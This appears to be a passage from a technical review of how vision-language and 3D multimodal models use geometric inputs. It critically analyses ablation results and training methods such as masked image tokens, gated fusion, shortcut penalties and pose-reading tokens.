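The questions ask for the compass direction from one block to another, which of two blocks is nearer to a third, whether one block contains another, whether a marked point lies inside a block, which block has the largest or smallest area, and which boundary is nearest to or farthest from a point. The team trained the model on Chinese cities only. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

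| Region | Cue removed | Direction | Nearer block | Contains | Point inside | Area | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Placement | −63.9 | −30.1 | −20.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −23.6 |
| China | Corners | +1.4 | −4.6 | −17.5 | −0.6 | −4.3 | +0.1 |
| China | Identifiers | −13.1 | −8.7 | −8.7 | −7.2 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| US | Placement | −61.4 | −28.1 | −33.7 | −1.1 | −4.0 | −26.7 |
| US | Corners | −2.7 | −4.1 | −17.2 | −0.3 | −7.2 | +0.4 |
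| US | Identifiers | −10.8 | −22.6 | −10.8 | −12.9 | −8.4 | −6.2 |
| Singapore | Placement | −60.8 | −26.5 | −37.8 | −2.5 | −4.5 | −28.0 |
| Singapore | Corners | −0.2 | −4.8 | −9.7 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −3.2 |
| Singapore | Identifiers | −27.2 | −14.3 | −18.0 | −6.8 | −11.5 | −12.0 |

Placement clearly mattered most. In China, removing it cut accuracy on direction from 80.4% to 16.5%, where chance is 12.5%, and accuracy on which block is nearer from 80.7% to 50.6%, where chance is 50%. In both cases the model lost almost all of its accuracy above chance. Questions about area serve as a control, because a block's size doesn't depend on where it is. Accuracy on those fell by at most 4.5 points, so the ablation hadn't simply broken the model.

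The image couldn't replace the missing placement information on these questions. The blocks in GeoVec-VLM's images aren't labeled, so a model can't tell from the image alone which one is block A.

Removing placement had surprisingly little effect on how well GeoVec-VLM judged whether a marked point lies inside a block. The marker appears in the image, and the model has to know where the block is to answer. It may have another source for the block's location. When the model gathers information about a block, an attention mask restricts it to the image patches that the block covers. If the ablation left that mask intact, the model could still check whether any of those patches contained the marker. Fei and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which they could test by altering the mask as well.

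The corner results have a similar problem. Removing the corners lowered accuracy on area by only 4 to 8 points, but the boundary tokens still gave the displacement from one end of each stretch to the other. Adding these displacements in order reproduces the outline, so the input still contained the shape.

Removing the identifiers lowered accuracy on direction by 11 to 27 points, which is harder to explain because the direction from one block to another doesn't depend on which ring a corner belongs to. Fei and colleagues conclude that identifiers help the model organise the other geometry. That may be right, but accuracy may also have dropped because tokens without identifiers are unlike anything in training. Swapping identifiers instead of removing them would have helped separate the two explanations.

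The effect of the same intervention also varied by place. Removing placement lowered accuracy on containment by 20 points in China and 38 in Singapore. The team links such differences to changes in the size and complexity of the blocks. They give no confidence intervals, but each task had 1,800 questions in China and in the US, and 600 in Singapore. If we treat the runs as separate samples with accuracy near 80%, the 95% margins on the difference between two runs are about ±2.6 points for China and the US and ±4.5 for Singapore. Many of the small changes in the table could therefore be noise, but not the large ones.

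Fei and colleagues also tested the match between geometry and appearance by marking a point in the image and scoring each polygon as a candidate for the block containing it. The top-scoring polygon was correct in 85% of cases with the correct geometry and 24% with shuffled geometry.

Another of their experiments shows that geometry tokens can contain useful information without improving the model's answers. The team removed the modules that connect the geometry to the objects and relations in the question, but kept the geometry tokens. Decoders attached directly to those tokens were right 70% to 80% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 37% to 57% of the time, depending on the task.

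Results also depend on how coordinates enter the model. With the same base model and training data, a version given the polygons as text scored 24.9% on direction, compared with 80.4% for the full GeoVec-VLM. In Zhang and colleagues' ScanReQA study, language models given coordinates as text scored 5 to 10 points below point-cloud models on three benchmarks, although the language models had not been fine-tuned.

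### Adding noise and moving the point cloud

In *Think-Capture* (2026), a VLM calls other networks to estimate 3D coordinates and object outlines, then reasons from the results. Before any training on this procedure, the VLM scored 39.9%. Two levels of random noise in the coordinates lowered the score to 32.8% and 26.7%, so the estimated coordinates influenced the answers. Deleting some outline pixels lowered it only to 37.2% and 36.2%. These smaller drops don't show that outlines matter less than coordinates, because coordinate noise and missing pixels have no common scale.

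Shifting and rotating a whole point cloud changes the coordinates but none of the distances between points. *Direction-aware 3D Large Multimodal Models* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tests the ordinary trained version of 3D-LLaVA, a model that reads the point cloud of a room, on point clouds shifted and rotated into the frame of a camera. On ScanRefer, the average overlap between the predicted and the true object fell from 42.6% to 37.5%. Scores on three other benchmarks fell by 2.7 to 6.6 points.

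A model that used only the distances between points would have scored the same, so 3D-LLaVA must depend on the coordinate frame in some way, though not necessarily a useful one. If the camera was tilted when it took the picture, the floor of the moved room is no longer level, and an encoder trained on level floors could do worse for that reason alone.

### Camera poses that face the answer

In a scan of a whole room, left and right depend on where the viewer is standing. Liu and colleagues count 46.7% of ScanQA questions as needing such a direction, but the benchmark gives no viewpoint. They therefore chose a camera pose for each question, moved the point cloud into that camera's frame, and trained 3D-LLaVA on the result.

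Retraining raised the ScanRefer score from 42.6% to 55.4%, a benefit of 12.8 points. According to the supplement to *Direction-aware 3D Large Multimodal Models*, the retrained model scored 42.9% when given random camera poses at test time. This is a reliance of 12.5 points, so the model evidently uses the pose.

It is less clear what the model uses the pose for. To choose a pose, the team looked up the object in question and picked a camera that could see it. The correct object is therefore somewhere in front of the viewer, so the pose reveals roughly where the answer is. This hint can be very strong. When the team always used the camera that saw the most of the object, the score reached 68.5%. For the 55.4% result, they discarded the best and worst 30% of the candidate cameras and chose at random from the rest.

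The supplement gives two main arguments against this objection. The first is that the team froze the point-cloud encoder, so it couldn't learn a shortcut. But they trained the language model and the layer that feeds it, and either could learn that the answer tends to be straight ahead. The second is that random poses lowered the score only to 42.9%, while the team would expect a model using a shortcut to fall below the original 42.6%. That isn't convincing, because a model whose whole gain came from the hint could also fall back to about its original score without it.

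If poses help by showing the model which side is left and which is right, the gain should be concentrated in questions that need a direction. On ScanQA, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on those questions and 0.9 on the others, but on Scan2Cap the gains were about the same, at 3.3 and 3.0 points. A better test would use a camera chosen without reference to the answer, such as one with a view of another object mentioned in the question.

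The team also reports a version given random poses instead of the chosen ones, apparently in training as well. It scored 39.0% on ScanRefer, below the model without poses, so the extra processing doesn't explain the gain.

GeoReader provides cleaner evidence that a model can use camera poses. Li and colleagues gave it the poses of the photographs in the question, and they hadn't used the answer to choose those photographs. Shuffling the poses lowered its score by 26 points.

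### 3D video models on new rooms

*Probing VideoLLMs for 3D Awareness*, a Brown University study by Bozheng Li, tests whether models with added 3D information do better than the video model they started from. It uses Beacon3D, a benchmark whose designers checked that every question has a clear answer. The benchmark covers rooms from three collections of scans, and most of the 3D models had trained on rooms from one of them, ScanNet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaVA-Video and five models built on it.

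| Model | Added 3D information | ScanNet | MultiScan | 3RScan | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | None | 67.2 | 53.9 | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Video-3D-LLM | Coordinates | 59.8 | 40.5 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| 3DRS | VGGT features as training targets | 60.8 | 39.7 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| VLM-3R | Features from a geometry encoder | 62.5 | 41.1 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| GS-Reasoner | Features from a point-cloud encoder | 68.5 | 40.9 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
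| ROSS3D | Coordinates, with image reconstruction in training | 67.4 | 54.0 | 58.4 | 61.8 |

None of the 3D models beat LLaVA-Video overall. Li concludes that most of them had overfitted to familiar benchmarks rather than learned about 3D space. The MultiScan scores support the overfitting part of that conclusion, since four of the five models lost about 13 points there.

These results are much weaker evidence about the effect of the 3D information, because the 3D models differ from LLaVA-Video in their training data as well as their inputs. Much of the 3D models' training data consists of simple questions with short answers. ROSS3D and Video-3D-LLM both receive coordinates and were trained on the same data, yet ROSS3D scored 8 points higher, so coordinates alone can't explain the losses. Measuring the benefit of coordinates would require comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same questions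 without them.

Li also didn't remove the coordinates at test time, so the study doesn't measure how much the model relies on them. A model could rely heavily on coordinates and still do badly in new rooms, for instance if the new scans used a different coordinate frame. 3D-LLaVA's losses after a simple change of frame show that this is plausible.

### Reversing the frames

Li tested frame order separately, on models that receive no explicit 3D input. Each model answered the Beacon3D questions twice, once with 32 frames in their normal order and once with them reversed. The rooms are static and the questions aren't about time, so the correct answers stay the same. Unlike in most ablations, sensitivity to the change is therefore a fault in the model rather than evidence that it uses geometry.

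Accuracy hardly changed, but many individual answers did. Li reports a ratio, r, which is the share of questions whose correctness differed between the two orders, out of those that the model got right at least once. If a is the average accuracy over both orders, the share of all questions that changed is

d = r × a / (1 − r/2)

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | r (%) | d (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
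| LLaVA-OneVision, trained on single images | 0.04 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| LLaVA-Video | 0.94 | 15.8 | 10.5 |
| LLaVA-Video with spatial captions | 0.57 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| The same, with shuffled frames in training | 0.25 | 14.3 | 9.7 |

For LLaVA-Video, about one answer in ten switched between right and wrong, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Some of the switches may be unrelated to the frame order, because the models answered in their own words and GPT-5 graded the answers. Li doesn't report how many answers change when the test is repeated with the frames in the same order.

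LLaVA-Video started from the LLaVA-OneVision model in the table and was then trained on videos, so video training seems to have made it somewhat more sensitive to order. Shuffling the frames during the extra training on captions reduced that sensitivity only slightly. Li attributes the remaining sensitivity to the language model's causal mask.

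## Training a model to use geometry it had ignored

If an ablation shows that a model ignores geometry it needs, a developer can try training the model differently. Researchers have proposed three reasons why models ignore geometry, each suggesting a different remedy. The model may be able to answer most of the training questions from images or text alone. The geometry may reach the language model in a form it can't use. Or larger signals may mask the positional ones.

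Researchers usually judge these remedies by benchmark scores, but a higher score doesn't show that the model now uses the geometry. Masking part of the input can make a model more robust in general, and extra parameters can help with almost anything. A more direct check is to run the same ablation on a model trained the standard way and on one trained the new way:

change in reliance = (G₁ − A₁) − (G₀ − A₀)

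G is the intact score, A is the ablated score, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for standard and new training. Suppose the new training raises the intact score from 50 to 52. If the ablated score also rises, from 49 to 51, the model has improved without relying more on geometry. If the ablated score instead falls from 49 to 45, reliance, which is the intact score minus the ablated score, grows from 1 point to 7. Reliance also grows if the intact score stays at 50 and the ablated score falls to 45, but in that case the only change is that the model performs worse without geometry.

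### Hiding parts of the image

GeoSR, the model that Zhang and colleagues built in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, tests the idea that image shortcuts are to blame. During training, with probability 0.5, it sets 80% of the image tokens to zero:

F̃_V = m ⊙ F_V

where F_V are the image tokens and m is 0 for hidden tokens and 1 for the rest. For static scenes, the hidden tokens are a random selection. For videos with moving objects, a small set of learned tokens first reads the question and then attends to the geometry, and GeoSR hides the image tokens at the places that received the most attention. To answer, the model has to get the missing information from the geometry. Masking is off at test time.

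GeoSR also replaces the usual way of combining the two kinds of token with a learned gate:

α = σ(W[V, G] + b)

F = α ⊙ V + (1 − α) ⊙ G

V and G are the image and geometry tokens after normalization, W and b are learned, and σ keeps α between 0 and 1. Each dimension of each token has its own α, so the model can rely mainly on geometry in one part of the image and on appearance in another.

The team trained six versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for each of two benchmarks: VSI-Bench for static rooms, and DSR-Bench, which has 1,484 questions about moving scenes. These are the average scores:

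| Geometry | Static | Static, masked training | Moving | Moving, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 58.1 |
| Standard fusion | 50.2 | 50.0 | 62.8 | 64.7 |
| Gated fusion | 50.9 | 51.9 | 64.9 | 66.1 |

With standard fusion and no masking, adding geometry raised the score by 0.4 points in static scenes and lowered it by 1.2 points in moving ones. The paper calls this pattern reproducible, but it gives only one score per version, and 1.2 points is about 18 questions. By McNemar's test, that difference would be significant only if fewer than about 84 questions were answered correctly by one version and incorrectly by the other, and two separately trained models probably differ on more. The results are good evidence that the geometry helped little, but they only weakly support the claim that it did harm.

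The full GeoSR scored 2.1 points above the unmasked model without geometry on both benchmarks. Masking doesn't seem to help training in general, because without geometry it lowered the score for moving scenes by 5.9 points. It helped on those scenes only when the model had geometry to fill the gaps, as one would expect if masking teaches the model to use it. The gate's contribution is less clear, because it also adds parameters and puts both kinds of token on a similar scale, and either could explain some of the improvement.

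The pattern across question types also suggests that GeoSR uses geometry. It scored 5.5 points higher than the unmasked model without geometry on relative direction, 5.2 higher on route planning, and 2.6 to 2.9 higher on room size and the two kinds of distance. It scored slightly lower on counting, object size and order of appearance. Geometry from the wrong scene had hurt Xun and colleagues' GT-VLM most on question types where GeoSR gained, namely direction, room size, route planning and absolute distance.

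The comparison with earlier models makes GeoSR look better than it should. GeoSR beat GSM, the previous best model on DSR-Bench, by 7.2 points, but the team's own model without geometry already beat GSM by 5.1. The team also compared masking probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on DSR-Bench itself, getting scores of 64.9, 66.1 and 64.5. Choosing the best of them may have raised the final score a little.

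Zhang and colleagues compared separately trained versions of the model and report no ablation of the finished model. Setting the geometry features to zero would be a poor way to do that ablation, because the gate would still mix a constant vector into every image token and weaken the image information. Using geometry from another scene would avoid this problem.

### Penalizing correct answers from images alone

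Zhong (2025), in *Where, Not What*, also blames image shortcuts for models' disregard of geometry. Zhong tested three models on ScanRefer. Under a lenient criterion for the overlap between predicted and true boxes, the models found 53% to 62% of the described objects with 3D features and 47% to 50% without them. Under a stricter criterion, removing the features lowered the share found by 10 to 15 points. The models evidently used 3D features to place boxes precisely, so Zhong's claim that such models largely disregard geometry is too strong.

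The proposed remedy, W2R2, is meant to make image features say what an object is and 3D features say where it is. The model processes each training example twice, once with both kinds of feature and once with zeros in place of the 3D features. The loss is

L = CE(o_fused, y) + λ · max(0, s(o_short, y) − μ)

The first term is the ordinary training loss for o_fused, the answer based on both kinds of feature. The second penalizes the image-only answer, o_short, when its similarity s to the correct answer y exceeds a tolerance μ. When the task is finding objects, s is the overlap between the image-only box and the correct one. Zhong set μ to 0.7 and λ, the strength of the penalty, to 1.5. Neither term directly enforces the intended separation of "what" from "where", so training may not produce it.

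As described, the penalty can't change the model. Zhong says that training blocks gradients through the image-only pass so that the model doesn't learn to do worse there, but the penalty depends on the model's weights only through that pass. If gradients do flow, the model can reduce the penalty by giving worse answers whenever the 3D features are missing, which Zhong wanted to prevent. Accuracy did vary with λ, so either the code differs from the description or the training runs varied by chance.

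W2R2 found 63.6% of the objects under the lenient criterion and 54.2% under the strict one, about a point more than the best earlier model in the comparison. Zhong doesn't report results for the same model trained without the penalty, so it's unclear whether the penalty caused this small gain.

Zhong didn't repeat the image-only test after training. A larger drop in that test would have been weak evidence that the model used geometry better, because the penalty targets performance with zeroed 3D features and could increase the drop on its own. A test after such training needs to replace the 3D features with something the training didn't include, such as features from another room.

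### Giving more weight to questions that text can't answer

Ma and colleagues applied a similar idea to shortcuts in text. Their training method compares the model with its blind copy and weights each token of the correct answer by

w = log p_blind(token) / log p_model(token)

Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5. The weight is 0.32 if the blind copy gives that word 0.8, as it might when the question asks what lets in natural light and the answer is "window". The weight is 3.3 if the blind copy gives the word only 0.1, so the word counts about ten times as much in training as in the first case.

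The scores below are percentages, computed with the lenient matching rule. Real-ScanQA is a version of ScanQA that the team filtered in the same way as Real-3DQA.

| Model and benchmark | Standard training | Reweighted training | Blind copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEO, SQA3D | 52.2 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| LEO, Real-3DQA | 19.1 | 29.3 | 13.6 |
| LEO, ScanQA | 32.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| LEO, Real-ScanQA | 6.1 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
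| Chat-Scene, SQA3D | 57.2 | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| Chat-Scene, Real-3DQA | 22.1 | 33.9 | 14.4 |

Scores rose on the filtered questions but fell on the full benchmarks. Ma and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of shortcuts. Chat-Scene got 591 SQA3D questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and its blind copy had answered 413 of them correctly.

Some of the rise in scores on filtered questions may come from the filtering, which left a set that was unusually hard for the original LEO and Chat-Scene. In the earlier coin-tossing example, filtering lowered each person's score to a third. If one of them tossed again for the remaining questions, their score would return to about a half without any gain in knowledge. The team could measure this effect by repeating the standard training with a new random seed and testing that model on Real-3DQA.

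The team reports that the retrained models attend more to 3D tokens, as evidence that these models use 3D input more. But attention isn't a reliable measure of use. Shuffling the 3D input is a better test. When the team did this to the original LEO, its SQA3D score fell from 52.2% to 46.7%, but the team doesn't report the same test for the retrained version.

### Teaching the geometry tokens to be readable

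GeoReader is based on the idea that a language model may need geometry in a form it can already interpret. Li and colleagues first train a small network, called a Reader, that turns each photograph's camera pose into one token. They give the Reader's tokens and the photographs to a VLM with frozen weights, and train the Reader so that the VLM can predict a written description of how the camera moved and turned. The loss is

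L = −(1/|T|) Σ log p(y_t | images, Z, y_<t)

Z are the Reader's tokens, y_t is the word or part of a word at position t in the description, and y_<t is the text before it. The sum runs over T, the positions where the text gives geometric facts such as distances and angles. The error signal passes back through the VLM but changes only the Reader. In the second stage, the team freezes the Reader and trains the language model to answer questions.

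The descriptions have to make clear which token should carry which pose. When the VLM described up to four photographs together, the final model scored 77.8% on MindCube-Tiny. Training the Reader on one pair of photographs at a time raised this to 89.2%.

Li and colleagues also report that GeoReader scored 89.2% with a frozen Reader, against 76.4% when they kept tuning the Reader during question training. They conclude that tuning can weaken what the Reader has learned. But the tuned version also fed its tokens directly into the language model, while GeoReader adjusts their strength to suit the question. A frozen Reader that fed its tokens in directly scored 78.6%, so freezing seems to account for only about 2 of the 13 points.

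The evidence for the description training is stronger. When the Reader was tuned during question training, the version without description training scored 54.7%, 21.7 points below the version with it.

Models can also learn to use geometry from question training alone. Li and colleagues added VGGT features to the same base model's image tokens in two ways, without description training, and reached 86.1% and 81.1%. VGGT computes its features from the photographs, so these scores are best compared with the 81.1% that GeoReader reached using estimated poses. Unreadable tokens were a problem for an untrained Reader, but description training isn't the only solution.

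Li and colleagues ablated the finished model. Its score fell by 12 points with zeroed poses and by 26 with shuffled ones, so GeoReader clearly relies on geometry. They didn't ablate the version without description training or the one with a tuned Reader, so we don't know how much the training method increased that reliance.

### Rescaling image tokens

*Beyond Semantics* attributed LLaVA's insensitivity to token order to image vectors being much longer than text vectors. To correct this, the team normalized the image vectors to roughly the length of text vectors, about 0.83 on average, and retrained LLaVA-1.5. In a second version, they also gave the language model features from earlier layers of the vision encoder, which may preserve more local detail. The table shows accuracy in percent. The first three rows are from the team's benchmark of drawn shapes, where "What is at the bottom?" is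 an absolute question and "Is the circle below the square?" is a relative one.

| Questions | LLaVA-1.5 | Rescaled | Rescaled, with earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, absolute position | 76.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Shapes, relative position | 36.9 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| Shapes, all | 56.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| GQA | 61.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| POPE | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.7 |

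Rescaling alone raised the score on shapes by 2.7 points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 2.5 points if we treat the answers as independent samples, and it doesn't include variation between training runs. Adding earlier layers raised the shapes score more, but it supplies new visual information, so it doesn't test the explanation based on length.

Afterwards, the team measured how evenly the models spread their attention over the image, on a scale where 1 is completely even. On the shapes, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.90 with rescaling and fell to 0.72 with the earlier layers added. The team interpreted the rise as a broader search for positions and the fall as a more confident selection. If both a rise and a fall count as signs of better spatial processing, the measurement can't test whether the model now uses position.

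Repeating the original shuffle on the retrained models could test whether rescaling made the language model use token order, but the paper doesn't report doing this. If rescaling had that effect, shuffling should now lower the CV-Bench 2D score by much more than the 0.33 points it did before. The paper attributes the second version's gains to spatial information from the encoder, which should make that version less sensitive to a shuffle.

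### Adding two-dimensional position encoding

Another possibility is that a single row of position numbers is a poor way to represent a picture. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, trained LLaVA-1.5 with four different image encoders, each with and without rotary encoding for height and width. These are the changes in score, in points, from adding the two-dimensional encoding:

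| Benchmark | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP2 | AIMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR (spatial statements) | +1.4 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| MMVP (visual details) | −6.4 | +7.4 | +5.3 | +4.7 |
| GQA (general questions) | +1.2 | +12.8 | +10.6 | −0.2 |
| CV-Bench 2D | −4.7 | +1.3 | −2.7 | −3.4 |
| TopViewRS (views from above) | −10.1 | −5.4 | −4.1 | −0.1 |
| TallyQA (counting) | −5.3 | −5.6 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | −17.8 | −9.8 | −13.0 | −2.0 |

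Alam and colleagues call the results mixed and conclude that two-dimensional structure isn't enough by itself. Some of the changes were consistent, though, with all four models improving on VSR and getting worse at counting and at views from above. The new encoding may conflict with the one the language model learned on text, a possibility the team leaves for future work.

The large gains on GQA should be read with caution because the standard model here scored only 33.2%, while LLaVA-1.5 scored about 61% in *Beyond Semantics*. The team used smaller images, which could explain the low score, but many answers could also have been in the wrong form. In that case, a gain may have little to do with position. The team also didn't ablate the position encoding after training, so it's unclear whether the models that did worse ignored the new coordinates or were misled by relying on them.

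### When the geometry is wrong

Relying more on geometry helps only if the geometry is good. Suppose images alone give the right answer to 75% of questions and geometry alone to 90%. A model that always follows the geometry then scores 15 points higher than one that uses only images. But if the depth estimator works badly in a new building and the geometry gives the right answer only 60% of the time, the same model scores 15 points lower.

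GeoReader's errors show how this can happen. In one question, the camera had turned 90 degrees for the second photograph and 180 for the third, according to the text, but the estimated poses put the turns at 50 and 124 degrees. This made the third photograph seem closest to the viewer's right, and GeoReader named the objects in it instead of the window in the second. In another question, a trailer was closer than a car, but the estimated depths put the car at 21 metres and the trailer at 25, and GeoReader chose the car. Li and colleagues selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. But the test with shuffled poses also suggested that false geometry can be worse than none.

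Estimated geometry isn't always worse in practice. Li and colleagues trained and tested GeoReader on six base models with annotated poses and again with estimated ones:

| Base model | Estimated (%) | Annotated (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 86.5 | 77.0 | +9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.2 | 85.6 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 94.3 | 92.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.4 | 92.5 | +0.9 |
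| Qwen3.5-4B | 82.2 | 83.4 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.1 | 89.2 | −8.1 |

Four of the six did better with estimated poses than with annotated ones. The annotated poses are coarse, giving only a position on a grid and one of a few directions, so they may leave out useful detail. Each model also trained on the same kind of poses it was tested on, so it could adapt to their usual errors. The table therefore doesn't show how a model trained on good geometry performs when given bad geometry.

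Forcing a model to rely on geometry also makes it discard other evidence that is often right. A household robot that assumed windows let in natural light would usually be correct. Chat-Scene's SQA3D score fell 8.3 points after reweighted training, largely because the model stopped correctly answering questions that such assumptions answer. W2R2's penalty goes further by discouraging accurate answers from images when the 3D features are missing, even though a robot with a broken depth sensor would need those answers.

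A better aim is for the model to rely on geometry when it is trustworthy. GeoReader's gate can't do this, because it sets the strength of the geometry from the photographs and the question alone, before the poses are supplied. It can learn that a question about turning needs camera poses, but it can't detect that a particular pose is wrong. GeoSR's gate receives both image and geometry tokens, so it could learn to discount geometry that doesn't fit the picture. A tester could check this by adding increasingly large errors to the geometry and recording where GeoSR's score falls below that of the version trained without geometry.
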